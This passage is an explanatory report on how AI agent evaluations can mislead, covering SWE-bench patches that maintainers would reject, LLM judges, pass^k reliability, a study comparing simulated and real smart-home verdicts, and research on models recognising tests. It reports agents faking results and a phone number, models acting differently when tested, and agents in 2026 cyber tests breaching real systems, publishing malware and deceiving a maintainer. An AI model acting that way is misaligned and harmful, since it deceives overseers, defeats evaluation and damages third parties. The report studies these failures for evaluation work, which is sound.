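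The comparison also doesn't detect what the agent read, since opening a confidential file changes no record. The timing of the second copy matters when devices respond slowly, as with SimuHome's dimming lights.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. SWE-bench uses such tests to grade agents on real problems from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests should fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken features that already worked.

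The tests can only catch problems that somebody thought to test for, and they can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers wrote many of them to check one particular change, so a different valid repair may fail. Because of flaws like these, SWE-bench is no longer a sound measure of how well the strongest models write code. It is still useful for finding what a test-based pass leaves out, because the projects' maintainers can review the same patches.

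METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports such a review. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, recruited four maintainers from three projects and gave them 296 patches written by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches much as they would ordinary contributions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

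To measure how much the maintainers' judgement varied, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. If every patch that failed the tests is counted as a rejection, the models' adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

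The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as a good patch from a person. It also rests on only 47 patches, so the true baseline could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 81%. An acceptance rate of 34% would then adjust to somewhere between 42% and 62%. METR's confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out, but a large gap remains at either end of the range.

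Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. All of them are false clearances for the claim "the project can use this patch as it is", but only the patches that didn't work are false clearances for the claim "this patch fixes the problem". Similarly, a smart-home agent could write a heater rule that works but has such an obscure name that the resident can't find it in spring.

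METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

The tests rarely seemed to reject good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. METR didn't choose these patches at random, so this is weak evidence about how often good patches fail in general.

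### When a model is the judge

A language model can grade things that are hard to write a test for, such as whether a refusal was clear. It can also give the same run different grades, and Pysklo and colleagues warn that it may reward style over correctness. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy and consistency in a pilot before relying on it. They found that a judge in one web-browsing benchmark accepted an empty reply as correct.

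A simple percentage of agreement with human graders can be misleading. Suppose 90% of runs are good, and a careless judge passes 90% of runs at random without reading them. It would agree with a perfectly accurate person 82% of the time, because

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa, the measure that Seo and colleagues reported for SimuHome's judge, removes this chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

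where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The careless judge gets a kappa of 0. A judge that agreed with the person 90% of the time, while still passing nine runs in ten, would get only 0.44.

Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no agreement measure of this kind. He chose the papers to cover different kinds of problem, so the share may not hold for the whole field. For scores used to decide whether a system may be deployed, he proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.

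### Reading the runs that passed

A correct final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it, so Kapoor and colleagues inspected the logs as well as the benchmark scores. They did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, they had GPT-5 read 1,634 transcripts and flag behaviour that matched written descriptions.

On AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web research, GPT-5 flagged the agent for breaking an instruction in 45% of successful runs. An agent might name the nearest bar and claim that it has wheelchair access without checking any source. That guess could pass the test, but the same kind of guess could be wrong for another user. People reviewed 49 of the flagged AssistantBench runs and agreed with 87% of the flags. Nobody measured how many violations GPT-5 missed.

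On CORE-Bench, the corresponding figure was 28% of successful runs. The rule there checked for incorrect field names or data types in the agent's report, so the figure mostly reflects formatting and doesn't measure cheating.

Kapoor and colleagues did find other kinds of cheating. In eight AssistantBench cases, agents came across the benchmark's answers online, although some ignored them and carried on with the task. On CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to run a paper's original code, one agent couldn't get a script to work, so it edited the file and put in made-up numbers. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, another returned a table of zeros instead of calculating the values. A heater agent could do something similar by writing "off" into the status record that the grader reads, without sending a command to the plug.

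The logs also contained actions that would have cost money in a real deployment. In tau-bench's airline tasks, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Kapoor and colleagues list these as failures, so they aren't evidence that the grader passed harmful runs. They also come from a version of the agent software that the researchers dropped from their results after they found during the inspection that its prompt included examples from the test.

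These cases expose a weakness in how benchmarks count failures. An agent that gives up without causing harm and one that spends a stranger's money both score zero. Two agents with a 60% pass rate may therefore differ greatly in the harm they cause, so a tester choosing between them should read their failed runs.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of bad behaviour in a successful run. The researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The app went live with one avoidable human intervention, but the log showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review process. A grader that only checked whether the app was in the App Store would have recorded an ordinary pass.

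Inspecting logs can also reveal failures that may not be the agent's fault. Across the three benchmarks in the leaderboard study, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues can't tell how many of those runs would otherwise have succeeded. To find out, they would have to restore each run to the moment of failure, remove the obstacle and let the agent continue.

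### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even a perfect grader judges one run at a time, and testers then have to combine the verdicts. For a whole test, pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k) are averages over the tasks. If an agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, the attempts are independent, and the test has N tasks, then

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k],

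pass^k = (1/N) Σ pᵢ^k.

A tester doesn't know pᵢ but can estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is the fraction of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, or C(c, k) / C(n, k). With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%.

Suppose two agents each handle ten household routines and succeed 80% of the time on average. Agent A always succeeds on eight routines and always fails on the other two. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on every routine.

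| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@7 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| pass^7 | 80% | 21% |
| pass^30 | 80% | 0.1% |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally reliable on every task, as B is. Calculating pass^7 as 0.8⁷ from the average alone gives the right result for B but badly underestimates A's.

If the tester runs each task only once, the two agents will usually look about the same. Single runs are common because repeated runs are expensive, and Kapoor and colleagues used single runs for most of their leaderboard for this reason. Pysklo and colleagues ran each Agent-Diff task three times under each condition, which is enough to start to tell an agent like A from one like B.

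In daily use, where pass^k is the relevant figure, Agent B would fail at each of its routines on about six days in a 30-day month. Agent A would complete eight routines every time, and the household could stop using it for the other two once it knew which ones failed. If one of those two controlled the heater, A's average would not make up for that failure, so a tester should also publish the result for each routine.

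Pass@k suits tasks where somebody can see a failure and easily try again, such as asking for a playlist. It is also useful for finding out whether an agent can do something at all. In the app-publishing study, Kapoor and colleagues caution that a single success under favourable conditions may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

To have a 90% chance of getting through a 30-day month without a failure, the heater agent would need to succeed on 99.65% of days, since 0.9965³⁰ ≈ 0.90. A tester would need about 850 runs in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent is that reliable. Repeating one simulated morning 850 times would measure only how much the agent's own behaviour varies, because the house, the residents and the plug would be the same every time.

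## Simulated passes checked against a real home

For *SimVerity*, a preprint from August 2026, Zhan and colleagues at Imperial College London sent the same commands to a simulated home and a real one and compared the verdicts trial by trial. Robotics researchers have also compared simulation with reality, but mostly to see how well simulated results predict real ones overall, not whether a particular test that passes in simulation also passes in reality.

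### The same trial in three settings

The first setting is an unmodified version of SimuHome. In the second, Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling smart homes, runs in a real home but sends its commands to virtual devices. This tests the real software without any hardware. The third uses the same software with real smart lights and battery-powered door sensors, and a camera records whether the lights are on.

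A written specification fixes the command, the devices and the time of each reading in every setting. In most trials, a script rather than an AI agent sends the commands. The study therefore mainly tests whether a home responds as simulated, and only a small part of it tests agents that choose their own commands.

The researchers fixed their grading rules and forecasting methods before opening the data reserved for the final test. They also stored a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the file.

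The camera has to pass a test of its own before its readings count. At the start of a session, the researchers record five frames with the lamp on and five with it off, and take the median brightness of each set. The camera qualifies only if

|L_on − L_off| ≥ max(10, 20 × MAD),

where L_on and L_off are the two medians and MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the brightness varies between frames. Suppose the medians are 120 and 40 and the MAD is 2. The gap of 80 is larger than the required 40, so the camera qualifies. In a sunlit room, the medians might be 200 and 190 with a MAD of 1. The gap is then 10, the requirement is 20, and the camera may not testify. Once it has qualified, the brightness halfway between the two medians becomes the dividing line between on and off.

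Changing daylight affected the camera's readings, which made this check necessary. The researchers threw out one early session because the camera could not tell two lamps apart at dusk, and another because a lit lamp looked too much like an unlit one at midday. If they had kept these sessions, they would have recorded some camera errors as lamp failures and others as successes.

### Verdict Fidelity and False Clearance Risk

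Zhan and colleagues compare the verdicts in two ways. Let V_Q be the verdict in the test and V_T the verdict in the real home, for the same trial and the same property. Verdict Fidelity is the probability that the two agree,

VF = Pr[V_Q = V_T],

and False Clearance Risk, the share of passes that fail in the home, is

FCR = Pr[V_T = fail | V_Q = pass].

A test can have both high Verdict Fidelity and a high FCR. Suppose a strict simulator passes 10 of 100 trials, and five of those 10 fail in the home. If the 90 trials it rejected would all have failed there too, the simulated and real verdicts match in 95% of trials. But half of the passes are wrong, which matters because developers act on the passes.

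Both measures leave out trials in which either verdict is "abstain", and the researchers report those trials separately. Suppose there are 100 simulated passes, and the camera check abstains on 40 of the matching real trials. If six of the other 60 fail, FCR is 10%. The outcomes of the 40 are unknown, so the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 6%, if they all succeeded, to 46%, if they all failed. Reporting the abstentions lets readers see how wide that range is.

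Reporting abstentions also makes it harder to get a good score by discarding awkward trials. In the main study, the researchers abstained on 20 of 1,090 comparisons. In all 20, the camera's frame rate was too low to establish the order in which several lights responded.

### Four meanings of success

All 240 trials in the main test of lights passed in the simulator. In the real home, the number of failures depended on how the researchers defined success.

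| Meaning of success | What the grader checks | Failures in the home | FCR, with exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command completed | Whether the change has taken effect when the software treats the command as finished | 240 of 240 | 100% (98.5–100%) |
| State reported | Whether Home Assistant shows the new setting at the chosen time | 20 of 240 | 8.3% (5.2–12.6%) |
| Effect observed | Whether the camera sees the change at the chosen time | 42 of 240 | 17.5% (12.9–22.9%) |
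| Effect settled | Whether the light ends up as requested | 0 of 240 | 0% (0–1.5%) |

These are the same 240 trials, graded four times. For the observed effect, FCR is 42/240 = 17.5%. The exact binomial interval runs from the failure rate at which 42 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance to the rate at which 42 or fewer would.

FCR can be 100% and 0% for the same trials because, as with SimuHome's dimming lights, the verdict depends on when the grader looks. If D is the time between the command and the visible change, the risk for a reading at time t is

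FCR(t) = Pr(D > t).

The share of simulated passes that the real home contradicts is 100% immediately after the command and falls to 0% once every light has responded. In every trial in this home, the completion check ran before all the lights had responded, and the settled check ran after they had. It would therefore be misleading to conclude from either check alone that the simulator is always wrong or always right.

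Completion is the most fragile of the four measures. Zhan and colleagues found that one agent read the old state because it checked as soon as its command returned, while another spent long enough on its closing message that the update arrived before it finished. A short wait could therefore greatly reduce a 100% failure rate without any change to the lights.

The 17.5% also depends on which trials the researchers included. All 42 failures followed "off" commands and came from readings taken within a quarter of a second. A lamp that fades out gradually would produce this pattern. If the researchers had added 240 trials with readings only after the lamps had settled, the combined FCR would have been 8.75% for the same lamps. Testers should therefore publish the rate for each command and reading time beside any average.

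The 12.9–22.9% interval allows for chance variation between repeated trials, but the trials came from a few lights in one home. A different make of lamp could have a true rate well outside that range.

Few residents would notice that a lamp took a fifth of a second to turn off, but an agent can check the lamp's state before then. If the state is still "on", the agent might report a failure or send the command again. A second "off" command does no harm, but a second toggle command would switch the lamp back on.

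Another group of 90 trials tested whether operating one device left a second device's reported state unchanged. All 90 passed in the simulator, but 16 failed in the home. An agent triggered by changes in the second device's reported state could have reacted to something that never happened.

### When an agent gives the commands

To check that the pattern was not limited to scripts, the researchers had a language-model agent plan and carry out 32 trials on real lights. All 32 failed the completion check, 4 failed the reported-state check, 12 failed the camera check, and none failed once the lights had settled. The camera took its readings 0.4 to 0.7 seconds later than planned. If the lamps dim steadily, the delay could only have hidden failures, so 12 is probably an underestimate of how many would have failed at the planned times.

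A second agent, a ReAct agent that alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, was harder to evaluate because it chose the specified action in only 23 of 32 trials. It did something else in six trials and nothing in three. If the agent never tries to switch off a lamp in the real home, that run cannot be used to check a simulated pass for switching it off. The researchers had required the chosen action to match the specified one in at least 80% of trials, so they reported no failure rate for this agent.

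In further simulations, two custom agent programs running on a small local model matched the specified actions in 52% to 88% of trials. Hermes, an existing agent program, matched all of them with the same model. The ReAct program also reached 100% when the researchers connected it to xAI's Grok 4.5. The ReAct design therefore can't be the sole cause of the earlier failures, but the switch changed the model, the provider and the serving software together, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

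### Predicting which passes will fail

If some kinds of simulated pass are riskier than others, a tester could concentrate physical checks on those. Zhan and colleagues built a simple risk profile for this. It sorts past trials by the property tested, the direction of the command (on or off) or stage of the run, and the path through the home, such as a single light or a sensor that triggers a lamp. If k of n passes in a class failed in the home, the forecast risk for that class is

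(k + ½) / (n + 1).

The forecast is about 4.5% after no failures in ten trials and about 95.5% after ten failures. The added constants keep a small sample from giving a forecast of 0% or 100%.

The researchers then tested the profile on a physical-device path that they had not used to build it, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes in this test came from the second setting, where the real software controls virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The test is therefore evidence about whether what passes in the home's own software also passes on real hardware. It does not directly show that the profile can predict which of a simulator's passes will fail.

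The first round had 36 trials over three sessions, of which 7 (19%) failed the camera check and 12 (33%) failed the reported-state check. The second had 96 trials over eight sessions, of which 31 (32%) failed the camera check and 41 (43%) failed the reported-state check. Every light settled correctly in both rounds.

The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (r − y)², where r is the forecast risk of failure and y is 1 if the trial failed and 0 if it succeeded. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the trial fails and 0.64 if it succeeds.

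| Forecasting method | First round, natural light (36 trials) | Second round, controlled light (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass, with a 1% risk for every trial | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Use past rates for each path and reading time ("path-only") | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Look up past response times for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The top row shows the cost of trusting every pass. With 7 failures in 36 trials, the score is

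(7 × 0.99² + 29 × 0.01²) / 36 ≈ 0.191.

The risk profile beat the path-only method in all eleven sessions, but path-only was a weak baseline. Forecasting each round's overall failure rate for every trial in that round would have scored 0.157 in the first round and 0.219 in the second. Path-only did slightly worse than this in one round and slightly better in the other. It also ignored whether the command was "on" or "off", although this had made a large difference in the earlier trials.

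If each session were an independent coin toss, the probability of eight wins out of eight in the second round would be 1 in 256 (p = 0.0039). But the sessions all took place on one day in one home, and six of the eight produced the same pattern of results across their twelve trials. The result is good evidence that the profile works under those conditions, but eight sessions in eight homes would have been much stronger evidence that it works generally.

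The lookup table beat the profile in seven of the eight controlled sessions, and by a wide margin on average. In the first round, the profile scored better, but the uncertainty was large enough that the table might have been as good. Zhan and colleagues suggest that stored response times work best when conditions stay the same, while the profile may work better when they change. That is plausible but untested. Daylight should not affect how quickly a lamp responds to a command, so some of the variation in the first round may have come from the camera.

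The table looks better for a tester who can measure the actual devices under steady conditions. The profile would be more useful if it worked in homes where nobody has taken measurements, but the researchers have not tried it in such a home.

### Why a second simulator added no evidence

A tester without access to a real home might run the trials in two simulators and trust a pass only if both agree. The researchers tested this idea with the simulator that Siriweera, Rangila and colleagues (2026) present in *S5-HES Agent*. It covers 118 device types and generates labelled data for research in areas such as security and energy, without a physical home.

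The comparison reused 160 of the earlier trials on real lights, all of which SimuHome had passed. The second simulator works in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not evaluate 40 readings at 0.05 seconds. Both simulators passed the remaining 120 trials, including 21 that the camera had recorded as failures.

Bayes' rule shows what the agreement is worth. After the second simulator passes a trial, the odds that it will fail in the home are

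new odds = old odds × Pr(second passes | home fails) / Pr(second passes | home succeeds),

where every probability is for trials that the first simulator has already passed. Here the second simulator passed all 21 failures and all 99 successes. Both probabilities were 1, so the odds stayed the same.

Requiring both simulators to pass lowered FCR for the observed effect from 30/160 (18.75%) with SimuHome alone to 21/120 (17.5%), but the second simulator detected no failures. The rate fell because the rule excluded 40 of the 160 trials, and those had a slightly higher failure rate (9/40, or 22.5%). The apparent improvement was larger for the reported state, where FCR fell from 12.5% to zero because all 20 failures were in the excluded trials.

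Agreement between simulators could be informative if they could make different mistakes. Two simulators that both treat "off" as immediate will keep agreeing however many trials a tester runs. Siriweera and colleagues report that their simulated device behaviour is consistent with real datasets, but a simulator can match such data without modelling how quickly a particular lamp fades. A simulator built from measured response times might have detected some of the 21 failures.

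### Two other sites with no false clearances

Zhan and colleagues also had the procedure repeated in an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials), each with different devices and software. Every check of completion, reported state and settled effect that passed in simulation also passed at both sites.

This suggests that the 100% completion failures in the main home were specific to that home, not a general fault of simulators. The researchers attribute the difference to how the lamps' software reports changes. At both new sites, the software updates a lamp's reported state only after the lamp acknowledges the command, whereas the main home's software treated commands as finished before the state changed. A team that tested only the office might have concluded that simulated completion was perfectly reliable.

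The zeros do not cover observed effects at short delays. Neither site's camera could time a change to within a fraction of a second, so the researchers gave no verdict on those effects. The 80 trials in the second home were also software-only. An acknowledgement shows that a device received a command but does not confirm that its light went out.

Neither the risk profile nor any agents were tested at the new sites. The sites are evidence that the same procedure can be used in other people's homes, and that its results may be quite different there.

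### Reports that come too early or too late

In the second home, the researchers also found devices whose reported state changed 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device did. Some software does this deliberately. According to the documentation page *Optimistic Updates & Rollback*, when a user presses "On" for a Homematic smart-home device, Home Assistant shows "On" at once, then goes back to "Off" if the device's control hub does not confirm the command within 30 seconds.

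This makes an app feel responsive, but it can lead a grader to pass a failed run. Suppose an agent switches off the heater's plug and the command gets lost. A check after five seconds, which might seem late enough, would find "off" and pass the run, while a check after 40 seconds would find "on" and fail it.

Some devices never report their state. Home Assistant's *Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016) explains that the software can then show only an assumed state, which is the state the device should be in if the last command worked. If the assumed state is wrong, waiting would not correct it.

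| When the software changes the reported state | What can go wrong with the heater's plug |
|---|---|
| After the plug acknowledges the command | An agent that checks too soon sees the old state and may send the command again |
| Immediately, with a reversal if no confirmation arrives | The plug appears to be off for up to 30 seconds after a lost command |
| Immediately, with no way to confirm | The plug can appear to be off indefinitely |
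| At the next scheduled query | If somebody switches the plug on by hand, it appears to be off until the query |

Reported states can lag by much more than they did in the lamp trials. In every trial where someone turned on a television without using Home Assistant, the software kept showing the old state. This lasted at least about 160 seconds in the two cases the researchers could time properly. An agent's first command to turn the television on failed, and later attempts only sometimes worked. Those that worked also corrected the reported state.

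A resident could easily notice this kind of error. If someone switched on a heater by hand, an agent relying on a stale report might tell them three minutes later that it was off. The lamp trials would not have revealed this error because each began with a command from the software being tested.

Door sensors caused a different problem. The researchers opened and closed a door 20 times, but the software recorded 85 changes of state instead of the expected 40. They ruled out two possible causes but did not find the real one. An agent that uses a sensor like this to count arrivals and departures could wrongly conclude that the house is empty.

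### How far zero settled failures can reach

The main home's lights settled in the correct state in all 240 trials, which suggests that a simulator can predict the final state of a working lamp well. The researchers used approved lights, watched the home closely, and usually had one script in control.

The final state is harder to get right in ordinary homes. Ahsan, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Home, SafeHome* that device failures and routines running at the same time can leave a home in a state nobody intended. For example, a "leaving" routine might switch off the heater and the lights while an "arriving" routine, set off by a resident coming back for an umbrella, switches some of them on again. Each command could succeed and settle properly, but the house might still end up dark with the heater running.

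Their system, SafeHome, coordinates such routines. In one mode, the home always ends up as if the routines had run one after another, but they took up to 23% longer than without coordination. A tester could grade an agent by the same standard, starting two routines together and checking whether the final state matches either possible order. Neither the 240 lamp trials nor the repeats at the other two sites included such a test.

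## When the agent recognises the test, or the test reaches live systems

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because the text it reads can contain signs of the test, and those signs can affect what it does next. Anyone who relies on a sandbox result assumes that this didn't happen and that the agent's actions stayed inside the sandbox. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed evaluations in which agents had acted on real systems.

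Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning, or examining and altering its internal activity.

### Asking the model

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

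*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

These scores depend on how the researchers ask. Questions that suit one model can work badly on another, which lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The scores also depend on which model wrote the replies in a transcript. All six models in one comparison rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Regenerating the last reply, as OpenAI's deployment simulations do, did not remove such differences, nor did regenerating the last nine messages.

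The question itself may make a model consider a test when it otherwise would not have. AUROC stays the same if this raises every score equally, but changes if it mainly affects ambiguous transcripts. A model could also answer dishonestly, and Li and colleagues know of no study that has checked for this. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

Some models recognise only the format of a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models. The best score was 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.622 on prompts that varied format and purpose independently, and several models that had done well on the transcripts dropped to about chance. A model that relies on format might mistake a real user's pasted exam question for a test and miss a test that looks like a casual message.

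### Reading its reasoning and looking inside

A tester can instead count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, which avoids asking it a leading question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows Williams and colleagues in comparing this rate between safety tests and deployment prompts. The rates were similar except in tests that try to talk the model out of its rules, where Beam sometimes pointed out the attempt.

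A model that doesn't mention a test may still have registered one. For Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations. This gave a direction v, and the score of a new prompt x is

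s(x) = a(x) · v,

where a(x) is the prompt's activations. In all six open models, this score separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the score barely predicted which ones did.

Researchers can also steer a model by pushing its activations along such a direction while it writes. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards "evaluator", the models mentioned tests more often. The direction therefore affects what models write, even though it poorly predicts whether a given response will mention a test. Steering can also disturb unrelated behaviour, so a careful experiment includes steering along random directions for comparison.

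Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of detection, changed behaviour and internal control, and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave the same way in deployment.

### Which way the verdict errs

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, show test awareness rising. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Based on scores of its models' internal activity during automated audits, Anthropic reports that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's card gives little indication of whether those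 choices were better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. This suggests that the tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic also offers another reading, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse and that the same suspicion would protect real users too.

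A small outside experiment found something similar. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment.

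OpenAI found the opposite bias. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in comparable real situations. The test checks whether an agent heeds a warning it meets during a long task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test than in the real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

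The models' success seems to depend more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input. A heater agent could make the same mistake with a note reading "Do not switch off, medical equipment". If it took the note for a planted trick, it would switch off the plug and fail the test, even though it might have heeded the same warning in a real home.

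Those success rates alone could reflect differences between the cases, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong objective changed success substantially, in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since the line about measuring agent behaviour also hints at the objective.

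The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it underestimated how often they respect warnings.

Labelling a situation as real can also affect models in much the same way as labelling it a test. When Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Some individual models changed much more than these averages.

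If a tester doesn't know the direction of the bias, the overall failure rate leaves a wide range of possibilities. Let b be the share of runs that the agent takes for a test, and let h_T and h_R be its rates of unsafe behaviour when it thinks it is in a test and when it thinks the situation is real. The rate the tester sees is

r = b h_T + (1 − b) h_R.

Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 5% of sandbox runs and believes that 80% of the runs are tests. Its unsafe rate in the remaining runs, h_R, could be anywhere from zero to 25%, depending on how many of the unsafe actions happened in those runs. The tester could calculate h_R by counting the two groups separately, but only if they could tell whether the agent believed each run was a test.

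### Evaluations that reached live systems

The 2026 incidents all happened in tests of hacking skill, where breaking into a mock system is the assigned task. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in such a test had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks and came mainly from an internal research model.

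The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems in six runs. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left that access open.

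| Model | What its reasoning showed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | It eventually recognised that the target was real. In two runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. | It continued in all four runs. |
| Mythos 5, one run | It noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. | It published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems. |
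| Internal research model, one run | It treated real systems as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that its target was real. | It stopped. |

Anthropic says the models that recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. Its account describes this reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs, so the reason in the other two is less clear. The company withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations affected, which limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic cautions against ranking the three models, because they faced different situations.

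AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these agents did not break out of a sandbox. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

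The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, which leaves nine runs by Mythos 5, about 21% of its 43. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in a fresh test, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, which resetting the sandbox did not remove. A faulty prompt had also led some agents to think the task had no solution within its intended scope.

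### What the models believed

AISI cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real, and describes its evidence as mixed. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This could mean it knew it was deceiving a real person, but an agent might do the same to a character in an exercise.

The published evidence about OpenAI's models is also indirect. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and suggests that they may not have considered this cheating. That is a journalist's interpretation of what the models did, not a record of their reasoning. If they were looking for the answers, they presumably knew they were in a test, but they could still have recognised that Hugging Face's systems were real.

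A smart-home test could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a tester tells an agent that a home is simulated and asks it to get past the front-door lock, but the lock's address belongs to a real house. If the agent opens the door, the run is weak evidence about whether it would open a door it knew to be real. The run is still a serious failure of the test's isolation, because the agent has unlocked someone's home.

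The agent's mistake may matter in deployment too. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that its environment was staged. In the real cases that Hsu and Arnesen studied, models sometimes suspected a test during ordinary work. If, during a test, an agent dismisses evidence that a house is real, it might do the same with a customer's house, though six runs cannot show how often.

Anthropic later raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, not to a measured increase in harmful behaviour.

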